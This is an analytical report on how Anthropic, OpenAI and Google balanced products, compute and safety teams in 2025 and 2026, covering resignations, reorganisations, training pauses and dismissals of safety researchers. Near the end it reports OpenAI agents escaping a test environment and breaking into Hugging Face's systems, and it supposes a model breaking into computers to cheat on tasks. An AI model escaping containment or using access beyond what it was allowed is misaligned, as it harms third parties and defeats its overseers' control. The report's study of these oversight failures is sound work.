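Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 and warned that the company was behaving recklessly by continuing to develop advanced AI. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he joined more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters. They wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more powerful AI systems without human direction.

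Coxon objected to building stronger AI at all, whereas Jan Leike's complaint at OpenAI in 2024 was about products and compute. Anthropic was building stronger AI long before Claude Code, but the product still bears on Coxon's objection because by May 2026 it was writing most of Anthropic's own code and so was helping to build its successors.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". That opinion would have been unusual a few years earlier, when people who worked on AI safety were among the company's closest allies.

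Other safety specialists were joining. Joe Carlsmith left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in November 2025 to help design Claude's character, as he explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). Andrea Vallone came from OpenAI in January 2026. A few well-known hires are not enough to tell whether Anthropic gained or lost safety researchers overall.

### Does revenue pay for safety?

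Anthropic has long argued that it needs large models to do useful safety research, and large models need revenue. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) adds that a successful company with responsible practices puts pressure on others to copy them, which he calls the "Race to the Top". When people accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice.

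This is a plausible way for good habits to spread, though the evidence is Amodei's own recollection. He admits "a real tension" in the strategy, because it works best for the leading company but being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Anthropic therefore pushes its competitors to race towards both safer practices and superintelligence. He thinks this is a bad tradeoff because even Anthropic's practices are "woefully inadequate".

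Money accounts for little of Anthropic's political influence, which comes more from being one of the leading developers. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent a record $3.17 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, and Anthropic alone outspent the chipmaker Nvidia (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*). Anthropic's revenue that quarter was more than $11.5 billion (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic's quarterly revenue passed $11.5bn, up more than 14-fold*). The two companies' combined lobbying spending equaled less than three cents of every $100 Anthropic earned, so Anthropic hardly needed Claude Code's revenue to pay its share.

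Anthropic's influence doesn't always favour stronger rules. The company circulated a draft AI bill that leaked in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged that passing the bill might be no better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. A month later Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas.

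The main objection is that revenue also creates dependence. Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute (Forlini, 2026), and Mowshowitz put its commitments at roughly $800 billion. Even the lower figure is more than eight years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic expects to keep growing, but a company with bills of that size would find it very hard to stop releasing better models for a year or two.

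Mowshowitz also took the filing to mean that Anthropic's core business plan was to "close the loop" by using AI to improve AI, and that the company would lose to its competitors if this failed. In his November essay, Amodei called full recursive self-improvement "dangerous and ill-advised". The plan is compatible with that view if Anthropic keeps people in charge of the process, but it also gives the company a strong reason to get as close to full recursive self-improvement as it can.

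Shareholders have less power over Anthropic than over most public companies. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its investors' interests against its stated mission of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the directors, and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on other matters. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This structure protects Anthropic from impatient investors as long as the founders want to use it, but it doesn't protect the company from pressure by its chip suppliers or customers.

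### The six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after the shares began trading, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted better alignment and better security for its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. No incident prompted the decision. He called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

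The delay counts against the strongest version of the dependence argument, that a company with huge bills and new shareholders won't slow down voluntarily. Anthropic slowed down when it had commercial reasons to hurry. Its growth had slowed, and Mowshowitz reported that customers disliked several of its recent models while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. A month earlier, he had concluded that Anthropic wouldn't slow down alone. The delay also gives some support to the argument for revenue, since a company with $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's count, can afford to wait.

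But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thought its model slightly underestimated the effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, points out that Anthropic didn't stop its research and development. Researchers can keep improving their methods while the big training run waits, which makes up most of the lost time.

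The estimate measures how long the delay holds back dangerous AI, but Amodei's main aim was to improve security and alignment. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, that benefit won't appear in the estimate. The cost to Anthropic is also uncertain. It may have lost little revenue if it used the chips reserved for the training run to serve customers during the delay.

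Amodei announced a second measure that may do more to slow the technology. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into stronger ones. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic continued this policy as AI took over more of AI research, the policy would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. His group considers this far too little. It thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which would probably require an agreement with China.

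Third, Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safeguards can catch up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. This is the measure most likely to cost Anthropic money, because customers can't pay for an unreleased model and some will go to OpenAI or Google instead. If the pause lasts for months, Anthropic's accounts for early 2027 should show how much revenue it was willing to give up.

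## OpenAI and Google move researchers and chips to chatbots and coding, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI had been short of chips for longer than Anthropic. It took computing power from researchers to keep ChatGPT running in early 2023 and, according to its president, did so again in March 2025. Over the following year, its executives told staff to concentrate on ChatGPT, and then on coding tools. Google fell behind in coding and changed who ran its AI lab. Employees have described several kinds of research that were given lower priority at OpenAI, but very little of it was safety research.

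### The image generator that overloaded OpenAI

In March 2025 OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT, and users asked it for huge numbers of pictures in the style of the animation company Studio Ghibli. During the craze ChatGPT gained a million users in under an hour, compared with five days at its launch. Each image took a lot of computing power. "Our GPUs are melting," Altman posted, as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI limited the number of images people could make and delayed the tool for free users.

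That May, Altman said the surge had forced OpenAI to do "a lot of unnatural things". According to Kevin Okemwa of Windows Central, these included borrowing computing capacity from research and slowing down some features. The part about research is Okemwa's paraphrase, but Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made the same point in a company video at the end of 2025. He described "very painful decisions" to take computing power from researchers to meet the demand for images, and called this "sacrificing the future for the present", as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*.

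Brockman's account is better evidence than anything from 2023, when unnamed employees reported that chips were being moved out of research. He spoke on the record and blamed one product's unexpected popularity. But he was also arguing for enormous spending on data centres, so he had a reason to make the shortage sound severe. He didn't say how many chips moved, which researchers lost them or when they got them back.

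The shortage affected products too. Altman warned that future launches might be late, according to Techzine's *Why ChatGPT’s popularity could crush OpenAI*. In August 2025 he said OpenAI had models better than GPT-5 but "we just can't offer them, because we don't have the capacity" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI was therefore still using chips for research when it could have used them to sell better models.

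### Altman's code red

On 1 December 2025, Altman declared a code red, three years after Google's managers had declared one over ChatGPT. Two weeks earlier, Google had released Gemini 3, which beat OpenAI's models on independent tests. Altman told staff in a memo that it was "a critical time for ChatGPT" and that he was moving more resources to improving it and delaying other initiatives (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). The only delayed initiative Goldman names is OpenAI's plan to sell advertising, so Altman was putting ChatGPT's quality ahead of a new source of income.

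The code red may have changed less than its name suggests. By March 2026 OpenAI was showing ads to free-tier ChatGPT users and seemed to be launching new projects at the same pace as before, according to Tech Brew's *OpenAI’s new main quest is an old one*. In his memo, Altman also promised a new reasoning model within a week. A model that close to release must have existed already, so the code red can't have redirected much of the research behind it.

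Competition prompted this decision, rather than a rush of new users, but ChatGPT's earlier success had given OpenAI much more to defend. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, and OpenAI expected nearly $10 billion in revenue from it that year and hoped to raise another $100 billion from investors.

### Researchers who couldn't get chips

In February 2026 the *Financial Times*, citing ten current and former employees, reported that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's researchers have to ask senior executives for computing credits. People close to the company said that in the preceding months, researchers who didn't work on language models had often received none, or too few to test their ideas. The teams behind the video generator Sora and the image generator DALL-E felt neglected. A former senior employee said that anyone outside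 the main projects "always felt like a second-class citizen".

Mark Chen, the chief research officer, had described the same system from management's side in a podcast interview, Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025). Every one to two months, he and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, rank about 300 projects in a spreadsheet. Chen said that allocating compute was one way to tell the research staff of about 500 what mattered most. The hardest decisions, he said, were about projects that OpenAI "just can't fund right now".

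Jerry Tworek is the best-known researcher to leave over this. He ran the team behind OpenAI's reasoning models and left in January 2026, after nearly seven years, to explore "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*. He wanted to work on continual learning, which would let a model keep learning from new data without losing what it had already learned. People close to Tworek told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI's leaders rejected his requests for more chips and staff, and that the dispute ended in a stand-off with Pachocki.

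Pachocki objected on scientific grounds. People familiar with the dispute said he disagreed with Tworek's approach and thought OpenAI's existing language models were more promising. He may have been right, and even a lab with no customers would have to turn down some ideas. But Tworek's departure was awkward for OpenAI. Chen had just cited the reasoning models as evidence that the company backs unpopular bets, and Tworek, who had led that work, left the next month because he couldn't get support for another such bet.

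The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled* summarises a later interview in which Tworek said all the major labs were refining the same technology. Besides OpenAI's products, he blamed competition, which forced labs to keep showing strong results; rigid team structures, which made it hard to work across subjects; and very high pay, which discouraged researchers from risking their jobs on long shots. If he is right, some of this would have happened without ChatGPT's success, because labs with much smaller products behaved the same way.

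Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI in 2025 for a different reason, unrelated to a shortage of chips. He suggested that the company was drifting from impartial economic research towards work that promoted OpenAI.

OpenAI was hiring researchers as well as losing them. In January 2026 three researchers returned from Thinking Machines, a startup run by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati. Barret Zoph was to report to Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's products, and the other two were to report to Zoph. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, thought the three might want to do more applied research than they could at the startup. They also reported the possibility that Simo had seen a chance to damage a competitor.

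Chen rejected the *Financial Times*' account. He said that "long-term, foundational research" still received most of OpenAI's compute and investment, and that the company had hundreds of projects on questions "beyond any single product". He also argued that releasing products improved the research by providing faster feedback.

### "Side quests" and the end of Sora

Anthropic's surprise success with businesses, which owed a lot to Claude Code, changed OpenAI's plans. Simo called it a "wake-up call". In March 2026 she told a company meeting that OpenAI could not afford to be "distracted by side quests". She wanted staff to focus on coding tools and business customers, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly ditches its "side quests" strategy to focus on coding tools*.

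Tech Brew's list of side quests includes Sora, a web browser, shopping tools, a health service and a hardware device. These were mostly consumer products, so dropping some could have freed chips for research. Current and former employees told the *Journal* that having so many projects had been disruptive, with compute often moving between teams at short notice.

About a week after the news of Simo's speech, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. The app, which let people put themselves into short AI-generated videos, had come out in September 2025 and reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT. By January its downloads had fallen 45%. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* reported that Sora was using a significant amount of compute and that its closure also ended a planned deal for Disney to invest $1 billion in OpenAI.

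OpenAI had other reasons to give up on video. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Sora was unprofitable. Sora had also drawn complaints from celebrities' estates and from experts on deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos of real people). Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* pointed out that closing the app removed a category of legal risk before the share sale.

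Sora's closure is hard to classify as a cut to research or to products, because its team belonged to the research department but ran a consumer app. OpenAI said the researchers would continue working on simulations of the physical world, which could help train robots.

### What OpenAI spent on research

Spending figures give a better idea of whether research as a whole lost out. OpenAI filed its listing documents confidentially (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO as it positions itself for AI arms race*, June 2026), and in late October the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) expected it to go public the next year. But OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 leaked in June, and the *Financial Times* verified them, according to *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public* (Tolomia, 2026).

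The table combines those accounts with Epoch AI's estimates of how OpenAI divided its compute between research, which includes training new models, and serving customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes the 2025 split as roughly even, so the table lists half of that year's total for each.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending on compute | $6.8 billion | $16.3 billion |
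| Research compute | $5 billion | about $8 billion |
| Serving compute | $1.8 billion | about $8 billion |
| Research compute as a share of the total | 74% | about 50% |
| All research and development costs, including pay (accounts) | $7.8 billion | $19.2 billion |
| Cost of revenue, which includes serving customers (accounts) | $2.7 billion | $7.5 billion |

On these estimates, OpenAI spent about 60% more on research compute in 2025 than in 2024, while its spending on serving models to users more than quadrupled. Research therefore got a much smaller share of the total, but its computing power grew more than the spending on it did. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's total capacity roughly quadrupled during 2025. If research's share fell from 74% to 50%, researchers ended up with nearly three times as much computing power.

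The estimates are rough. Epoch AI based its 2024 figures on documents OpenAI showed investors that September, so the figures for the last quarter were projections. It also had to guess how many years OpenAI was spreading some research costs over. The figures for both years are meant to exclude the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models in Microsoft's own products.

The accounts also suggest that research's share fell less than the estimates imply. OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.6 billion for research and development in 2025 and $6 billion for costs of revenue. If all that money went on compute, about 64% of it was for research. OpenAI's research and development costs grew almost as fast as its cost of revenue, but they include researchers' pay, which rose for separate reasons. OpenAI's research spending clearly grew, but these figures don't show how far research's share of the chips fell.

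### Was Chen right about long-term research?

Research and development made up 56% of the $34 billion OpenAI spent in 2025, so Chen's claim about investment is easy to defend if all research counts. His claim about compute is harder to accept because it was about long-term, foundational research, which is only part of OpenAI's research.

If research received half of OpenAI's compute, long-term research could hardly have received most of the company's total. Even if research received 64%, long-term projects would have needed more than three-quarters of that share to have a majority. That is possible, and the balance may have changed by February 2026, when Chen replied. But to reach a majority, he would probably need to count a lot of work on the next language model as long-term research.

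He could do this without saying anything false, because most research compute doesn't go into the final training of a new model. Denain and Wu (2026) found in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI used only about 10% of its 2024 research compute for the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments of different sizes, training data written by AI models, basic research, and models that OpenAI never released. This supports Chen's statement on the podcast that OpenAI uses more compute for exploration than for training "the actual artifact".

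But exploration can mean testing a small improvement to the next ChatGPT model or a different kind of AI. The *Financial Times*' sources were complaining about the second kind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab doubles its research compute from 100 units to 200 and raises the share for language models from 70 units to 180. The compute left for all other research then falls from 30 units to 20, even though the total has doubled.

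A project can end up with too little compute even if its allocation grows. Researchers often need to test a new method on a large model to convince others that it works, and the models they are competing with keep getting larger. If a convincing test takes four times as much compute as it did a year ago, a team with twice as many chips may no longer be able to run one. This may be why some researchers said they had received compute but not enough to validate their ideas.

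Surges in demand make this worse, because when a product suddenly needs more chips, managers are likely to take them from the lowest-ranked projects. With a ranking every month or two, a slow project is also ranked many times before it has any results, and it could come last in any of those rankings.

Anthropic's split of compute spending between research and serving in 2025 looks fairly similar to OpenAI's. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on serving, or 60% on research, though the figures come from projections reported near the end of the year. Anthropic had stayed out of image, audio and video generation, so fewer product teams were competing for its compute.

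OpenAI responded to the shortage by renting far more chips. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) reported that the company's 2025 revenue was $13 billion, above its target of $10 billion. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. But revenue covered well under half of its costs, so investors were paying for much of this growth. ChatGPT's popularity was one reason researchers sometimes lost chips, but it also helped OpenAI raise the money that gave them more chips in total.

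### Google falls behind in coding

Google had plenty of chips. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 DeepMind could use the equivalent of about 1.6 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, compared with 1.7 million for OpenAI, though DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. If Google neglected some kinds of work, its priorities are at least as likely to be the reason as a shortage of chips.

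A DeepMind employee who had worked on training models said Google had not made coding agents a priority because it was racing to defend its search business from ChatGPT, according to Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (July 2026). If so, Google's response to the surprise success of ChatGPT left it badly prepared for that of coding agents.

The explanation is plausible, because Google had reorganised much of its AI work around the threat to search. But it comes from a single unnamed employee. A company could also have underestimated coding agents in 2025 without being distracted, since even Anthropic hadn't expected Claude Code to do so well.

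By July, Gemini 3.5 Pro, Google's most powerful model in development, was months late, and none of its models were among the ten most used on OpenRouter, a service that tracks which models its customers choose. Half a dozen current and former DeepMind employees told Axios that low morale was contributing to the delays. Noam Shazeer, a leader of Gemini, had gone to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper had gone to Anthropic.

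Employees disagreed about why morale was low. Some blamed Google's April agreement to let the US military use its technology, which several people had publicly resigned over. Others described exhaustion from always being a step behind. The military agreement had nothing to do with ChatGPT, so ChatGPT can't have caused all of the problem.

Google denied that poor morale was holding back its models or that large numbers of people were leaving over the military deal. It said that fewer of its AI staff had left in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2025, and that more than 90% of people offered AI jobs there accepted. These figures don't show how much Google lost when people as senior as Shazeer and Jumper left. Google also didn't address the claim about search and coding in the reply that Axios reported.

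In August 2026 Demis Hassabis stepped down as CEO of Google DeepMind and became its chairman and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. He wrote that he wanted "time and space to focus on the big picture" as AGI approached, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the lab's chief technology officer, took over and now reports to Pichai. He told staff that his main focus was delivering Google's plans for Gemini and that they had to work with "absolute intention and velocity".

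Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left at the same time with three senior colleagues to start a company called Discovery Loop. Dean told *The New York Times* that the company might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest, which suggests he found it harder to put science first at Google. Google is investing in Discovery Loop, though, so they can't have parted on very bad terms.

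Axios linked the changes to Google's struggle to keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic. The timing is consistent with that explanation, and Kavukcuoglu, the new leader, prioritized speed and Gemini in his memo. But Hassabis gave a different reason for his move, and the published parts of the memos don't say that product pressure forced him out.

### How much safety research lost

In March 2025, OpenAI moved compute from research to image generation. Brockman didn't say which teams gave it up, so safety researchers may have lost chips. The *Financial Times*' sources said that video, image generation and other work outside language models lost the most. The only safety researcher they mentioned, Andrea Vallone, reportedly left over an "impossible" task, and nobody said she had too little compute.

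Concentrating on language models may have hurt safety research less than other research. Most of OpenAI's alignment work studies those models, so it can use their training runs and is directly relevant to the people building them. A safety project on a kind of AI that OpenAI had stopped pursuing would be harder to justify. Some of the rejected research might even have made safety harder. A model that kept learning after release, as Tworek wanted, could change in ways that pre-launch tests had not covered.

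The move to coding also changed which harms OpenAI's deployment safety staff had to handle. Closing Sora removed one source of deepfakes, while agents that act for users raised new questions about who is responsible when something goes wrong. OpenAI has not published how many staff or chips it moved as a result.

There is even less evidence about Google. No published account describes DeepMind's safety researchers losing people or chips to search or coding. Hassabis published a safety framework in July 2026, shortly before he stepped back, and Kavukcuoglu wrote that the lab's mission to build AI responsibly "does not change". Alex Turner, a research scientist who resigned over the military contracts, complained to Axios that Hassabis was less consistently present inside the lab than Altman and Dario Amodei seemed to be in theirs.

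At OpenAI, the chip shortage affected safety most clearly by changing how Altman, the chief executive, spent his time. At the meeting where OpenAI told staff it was closing Sora, it also announced that Altman would stop overseeing safety and security. Chen, who already helped decide which research projects got chips, took over safety, and Brockman took over security. The change was meant to let Altman concentrate on raising money and securing data centres, according to a report by The Information that Axios cited.

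## OpenAI's separate safety teams are merged into research, 2024 to 2026

Mark Chen, who already ran research, took over safety when Altman stopped overseeing it in March 2026. OpenAI had been moving its safety work towards research since it closed the Superalignment team in May 2024. By August 2026 it had closed two more safety teams and put the rest under a research executive, and it was disputing a report that it had closed another.

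A reorganisation can reduce safety staff's influence even if they all keep their jobs and computing power, or increase it by letting them see new models earlier. The titles on an organisation chart don't show which has happened. That depends largely on who can see the risks and who can stop a launch.

### The teams that outlasted Superalignment

OpenAI's safety structure dated from 2023. Dave Willner, its head of trust and safety, stepped down that July, and the company eventually stopped looking for a successor. It divided the work among three groups, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), a *Verge* summary of reporting by The Information. The groups were Safety Systems, which would make sure OpenAI deployed its models safely, Preparedness, which would assess the models' dangers, and Superalignment. The table shows what happened to the first two and to two smaller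 teams.

| Team | Task | Leaders | Dates | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Systems | Safeguards and tests for models in use | Lilian Weng; Johannes Heidecke (2024 to July 2026); Saachi Jain | From 2023 | Still exists, under the head of research and safety |
| AGI Readiness | Judging whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI | Miles Brundage | Closed October 2024 | Other teams |
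| Mission Alignment | Promoting OpenAI's mission that AGI should benefit everyone | Joshua Achiam | September 2024 to February 2026 | Other teams |
| Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks | Aleksander Mądry; Joaquin Quiñonero Candela; Dylan Scandinaro (February to July 2026) | From October 2023; OpenAI denies closing it | Separate leaders for each kind of risk |

Brundage resigned in October 2024 and wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI, and that the world wasn't either. He didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. OpenAI then closed its AGI Readiness team, which left it without a team dedicated to the question of whether it and the world were ready. There is no evidence that OpenAI closed the team because of what he wrote.

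Altman had announced Mission Alignment only a month earlier. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company moved the team's seven employees to other teams and gave Achiam the new title of "chief futurist". Achiam said the team's research was "wrapping up", according to Tech Brew (2026). A spokesperson said the staff would do similar work in their new jobs (Çıtak, 2026). A team of seven with such a broad task must always have depended on persuading other departments, so its members may have lost little by joining those departments. But Achiam left OpenAI in July, about five months after he received his new title.

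The Preparedness team lost two leaders within a year. OpenAI removed Mądry in July 2024 without announcing it, and Candela had left by the following spring. A spokesperson said at the time that several teams now shared its work on capabilities, evaluations and safeguards. Scandinaro took charge of Preparedness in February 2026, according to *OpenAI Disbands Its Third Safety Team in Two Years* (2026).

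At the 2026 Musk trial, Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, still listed Preparedness among the company's safety groups. He also named Safety Systems, the alignment team, Model Policy and some investigative teams. According to *The Verge*'s *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, he said other teams were doing some of the research that had belonged to Superalignment and AGI Readiness, which suggests that OpenAI had dropped the rest.

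### Safety and research under one executive

In July 2026 Chen told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. The same week, Heidecke told colleagues he was leaving. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at the company, became interim head of Safety Systems. Zeff first reported the changes in *WIRED*, which had seen Chen's memo.

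Chen gave the pace of work as the reason. He wrote that OpenAI was training models much faster, that "release cycles have come down greatly", and that this had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He told *WIRED* that safety staff should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

This memo is valuable evidence because Chen was in charge of the reorganisation and wrote the memo at the time, for his own staff. He directly connects the reorganisation to faster releases, but takes the faster releases for granted. A company whose safety teams can't keep up could also release models less often, but the published extracts discuss only reorganising the teams.

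Heidecke's responsibilities had included alignment, the rules used to reward models in training, and tests for dangerous abilities, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. Stan also counted the reorganisation as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader. Heidecke left after the reorganisation, but the timing doesn't show whether he objected to it.

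He was one of several safety leaders who left that summer. Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked on the checks before ChatGPT's launch and later led safety teams, left in July. Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left after less than a year, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Whatever their reasons, OpenAI lost people who knew the history of its safety decisions while it was changing who made such decisions.

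### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

On 17 August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over its work, and different people were now responsible for biological and cyber risks. OpenAI described this as streamlining before its planned stock market listing. Constantin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* that no single team has the whole picture any more.

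OpenAI replied the next day: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain, whom it now called "our head of safety". The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report. Constantin added the denial to her article and admitted that she should have asked for comment before publishing. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) apologised for its own first version and said it understood that Scandinaro was no longer head of Preparedness but that nothing else about the team had changed.

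Both sides agree that different senior people are responsible for different catastrophic risks, but they disagree about whether those people still form a team. The disagreement is partly about what "team" means. Outsiders could resolve more of it if OpenAI said whether the staff share a budget and meet as a group, and who presents their combined findings to the Safety Advisory Group.

Under either description, responsibility for catastrophic risk has moved from Scandinaro, whose whole job it was, to Jain, who is responsible for safety in general, including ordinary problems with products that hundreds of millions of people use. Jain and the Safety Advisory Group can still see all the risks together, so Constantin's line about the whole picture may be too strong. But Jain has many other demands on her attention, and urgent product problems will often have deadlines.

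Some evidence also suggests the change was limited. Constantin found no sign that anyone had lost a job, although Engadget referred to "staff cuts". OpenAI had already described a similar division of the work in 2025. If both descriptions are accurate, the July reorganisation mainly ended a period of about six months in which Preparedness again had its own head.

### The case for a separate team

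Some dangers come from a combination of traits. Suppose one group tests whether a model can break into computers and another tests whether it cheats on difficult tasks. Each might report a manageable problem, but a model that does both could break into a computer to cheat. A team that looks at every risk is more likely to notice this danger if it receives all the results.

A separate team can also object more easily. Its leader hasn't promised to have the model ready by a certain date, and can take a complaint to the chief executive or the board without going through someone who has. Under the July structure, an objection from Safety Systems goes to Glaese and then Chen. Both manage safety, but they are also responsible for the research that the objection would delay.

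A named team is also easier for outsiders to follow. People could ask what had happened to the computing power OpenAI promised Superalignment because a specific team hadn't received it. If the same researchers had been spread across six departments, each with a slightly smaller budget than it wanted, the shortfall might not have made the news.

### The case for embedding safety staff

Superalignment is also the best argument against separate safety teams, because the team didn't get the chips it wanted even after a public promise. Safety researchers on the main training project can use its existing chips.

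Safety researchers who work within research can also change a model while it is still in training. A separate team that receives a finished model can recommend more safeguards or a delay, but by then the company has spent the money and chosen a launch date. OpenAI's Preparedness team was in this position in 2024, when it had one week to test GPT-4o. A researcher who had seen the model a month earlier might have found a problem while it was still easy to fix, perhaps by changing what the training rewarded.

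Early access helps only if safety staff are free to use it. An embedded researcher may know more about a model than anyone in a separate team would, but a warning may delay the work of a close colleague or of someone who decides on the researcher's promotion. Companies can reduce this problem by keeping a small independent group that can block launches, but OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only advise.

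### The escaped agents and the training pause

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one OpenAI team had noticed early signs of trouble in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not learn how significant those signs were.

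The July reorganisation can't explain why no one acted on the warning, because Safety Systems and Preparedness still had their own heads in May. People who favour separate teams could say that a strong central group would have recognised the danger, while people who favour embedding could say that the warning did not get from one team to another because they worked too far apart. Both explanations are guesses. OpenAI clearly lacked a rule requiring the people who saw the signs to tell the people who could act, and either kind of organisation can have such a rule. OpenAI promised clearer instructions on when to raise concerns, which teams must respond and who can stop a training run.

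In late July, AI safety experts told Nolan (2026) that the models might have crossed a danger threshold in OpenAI's own policy. The two-week training pause that OpenAI announced on 18 August covered reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks, for the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. Smaller experiments and work on customer products continued, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026).

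OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the pause as causing "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also dates OpenAI's finding about Astra's cyber risk to 7 August, about a week after the reported end of the Preparedness team. Whatever remained of the team's work still produced a very inconvenient finding, which counts in favour of the new arrangement, though much of the testing may have happened under the old one.

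OpenAI's new procedures gave safety staff some powers usually associated with a separate team. The most serious alerts now go to safety, security and research staff together. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI also gave priority to safety and alignment experiments when it moved its work to more secure systems, which was, at least for a while, almost the opposite of Superalignment's experience.

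The value of these powers will depend on what happens to the first person who stops an expensive run because of a false alarm. A written rule protects that person better than a general invitation to speak up, but managers will still decide how to treat them.

Outsiders mostly welcomed the pause. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, called it a positive sign and said the important thing was for labs to give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort, but said more researchers would have left without a pause. He told Axios that "market pressures" would partly determine how long such efforts last (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

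Freedman's point about researchers suggests that safety staff who are hard to replace can influence a company by threatening to leave, whichever team they are on. But each departure reduces that influence, and OpenAI had already lost several of its most senior safety people.

### Three dismissals in the autumn

The next dispute was about what embedded safety researchers may tell outsiders. On 1 October *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three of them, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A week later the three researchers published a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. They denied mishandling sensitive information and said their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

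OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni worked with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

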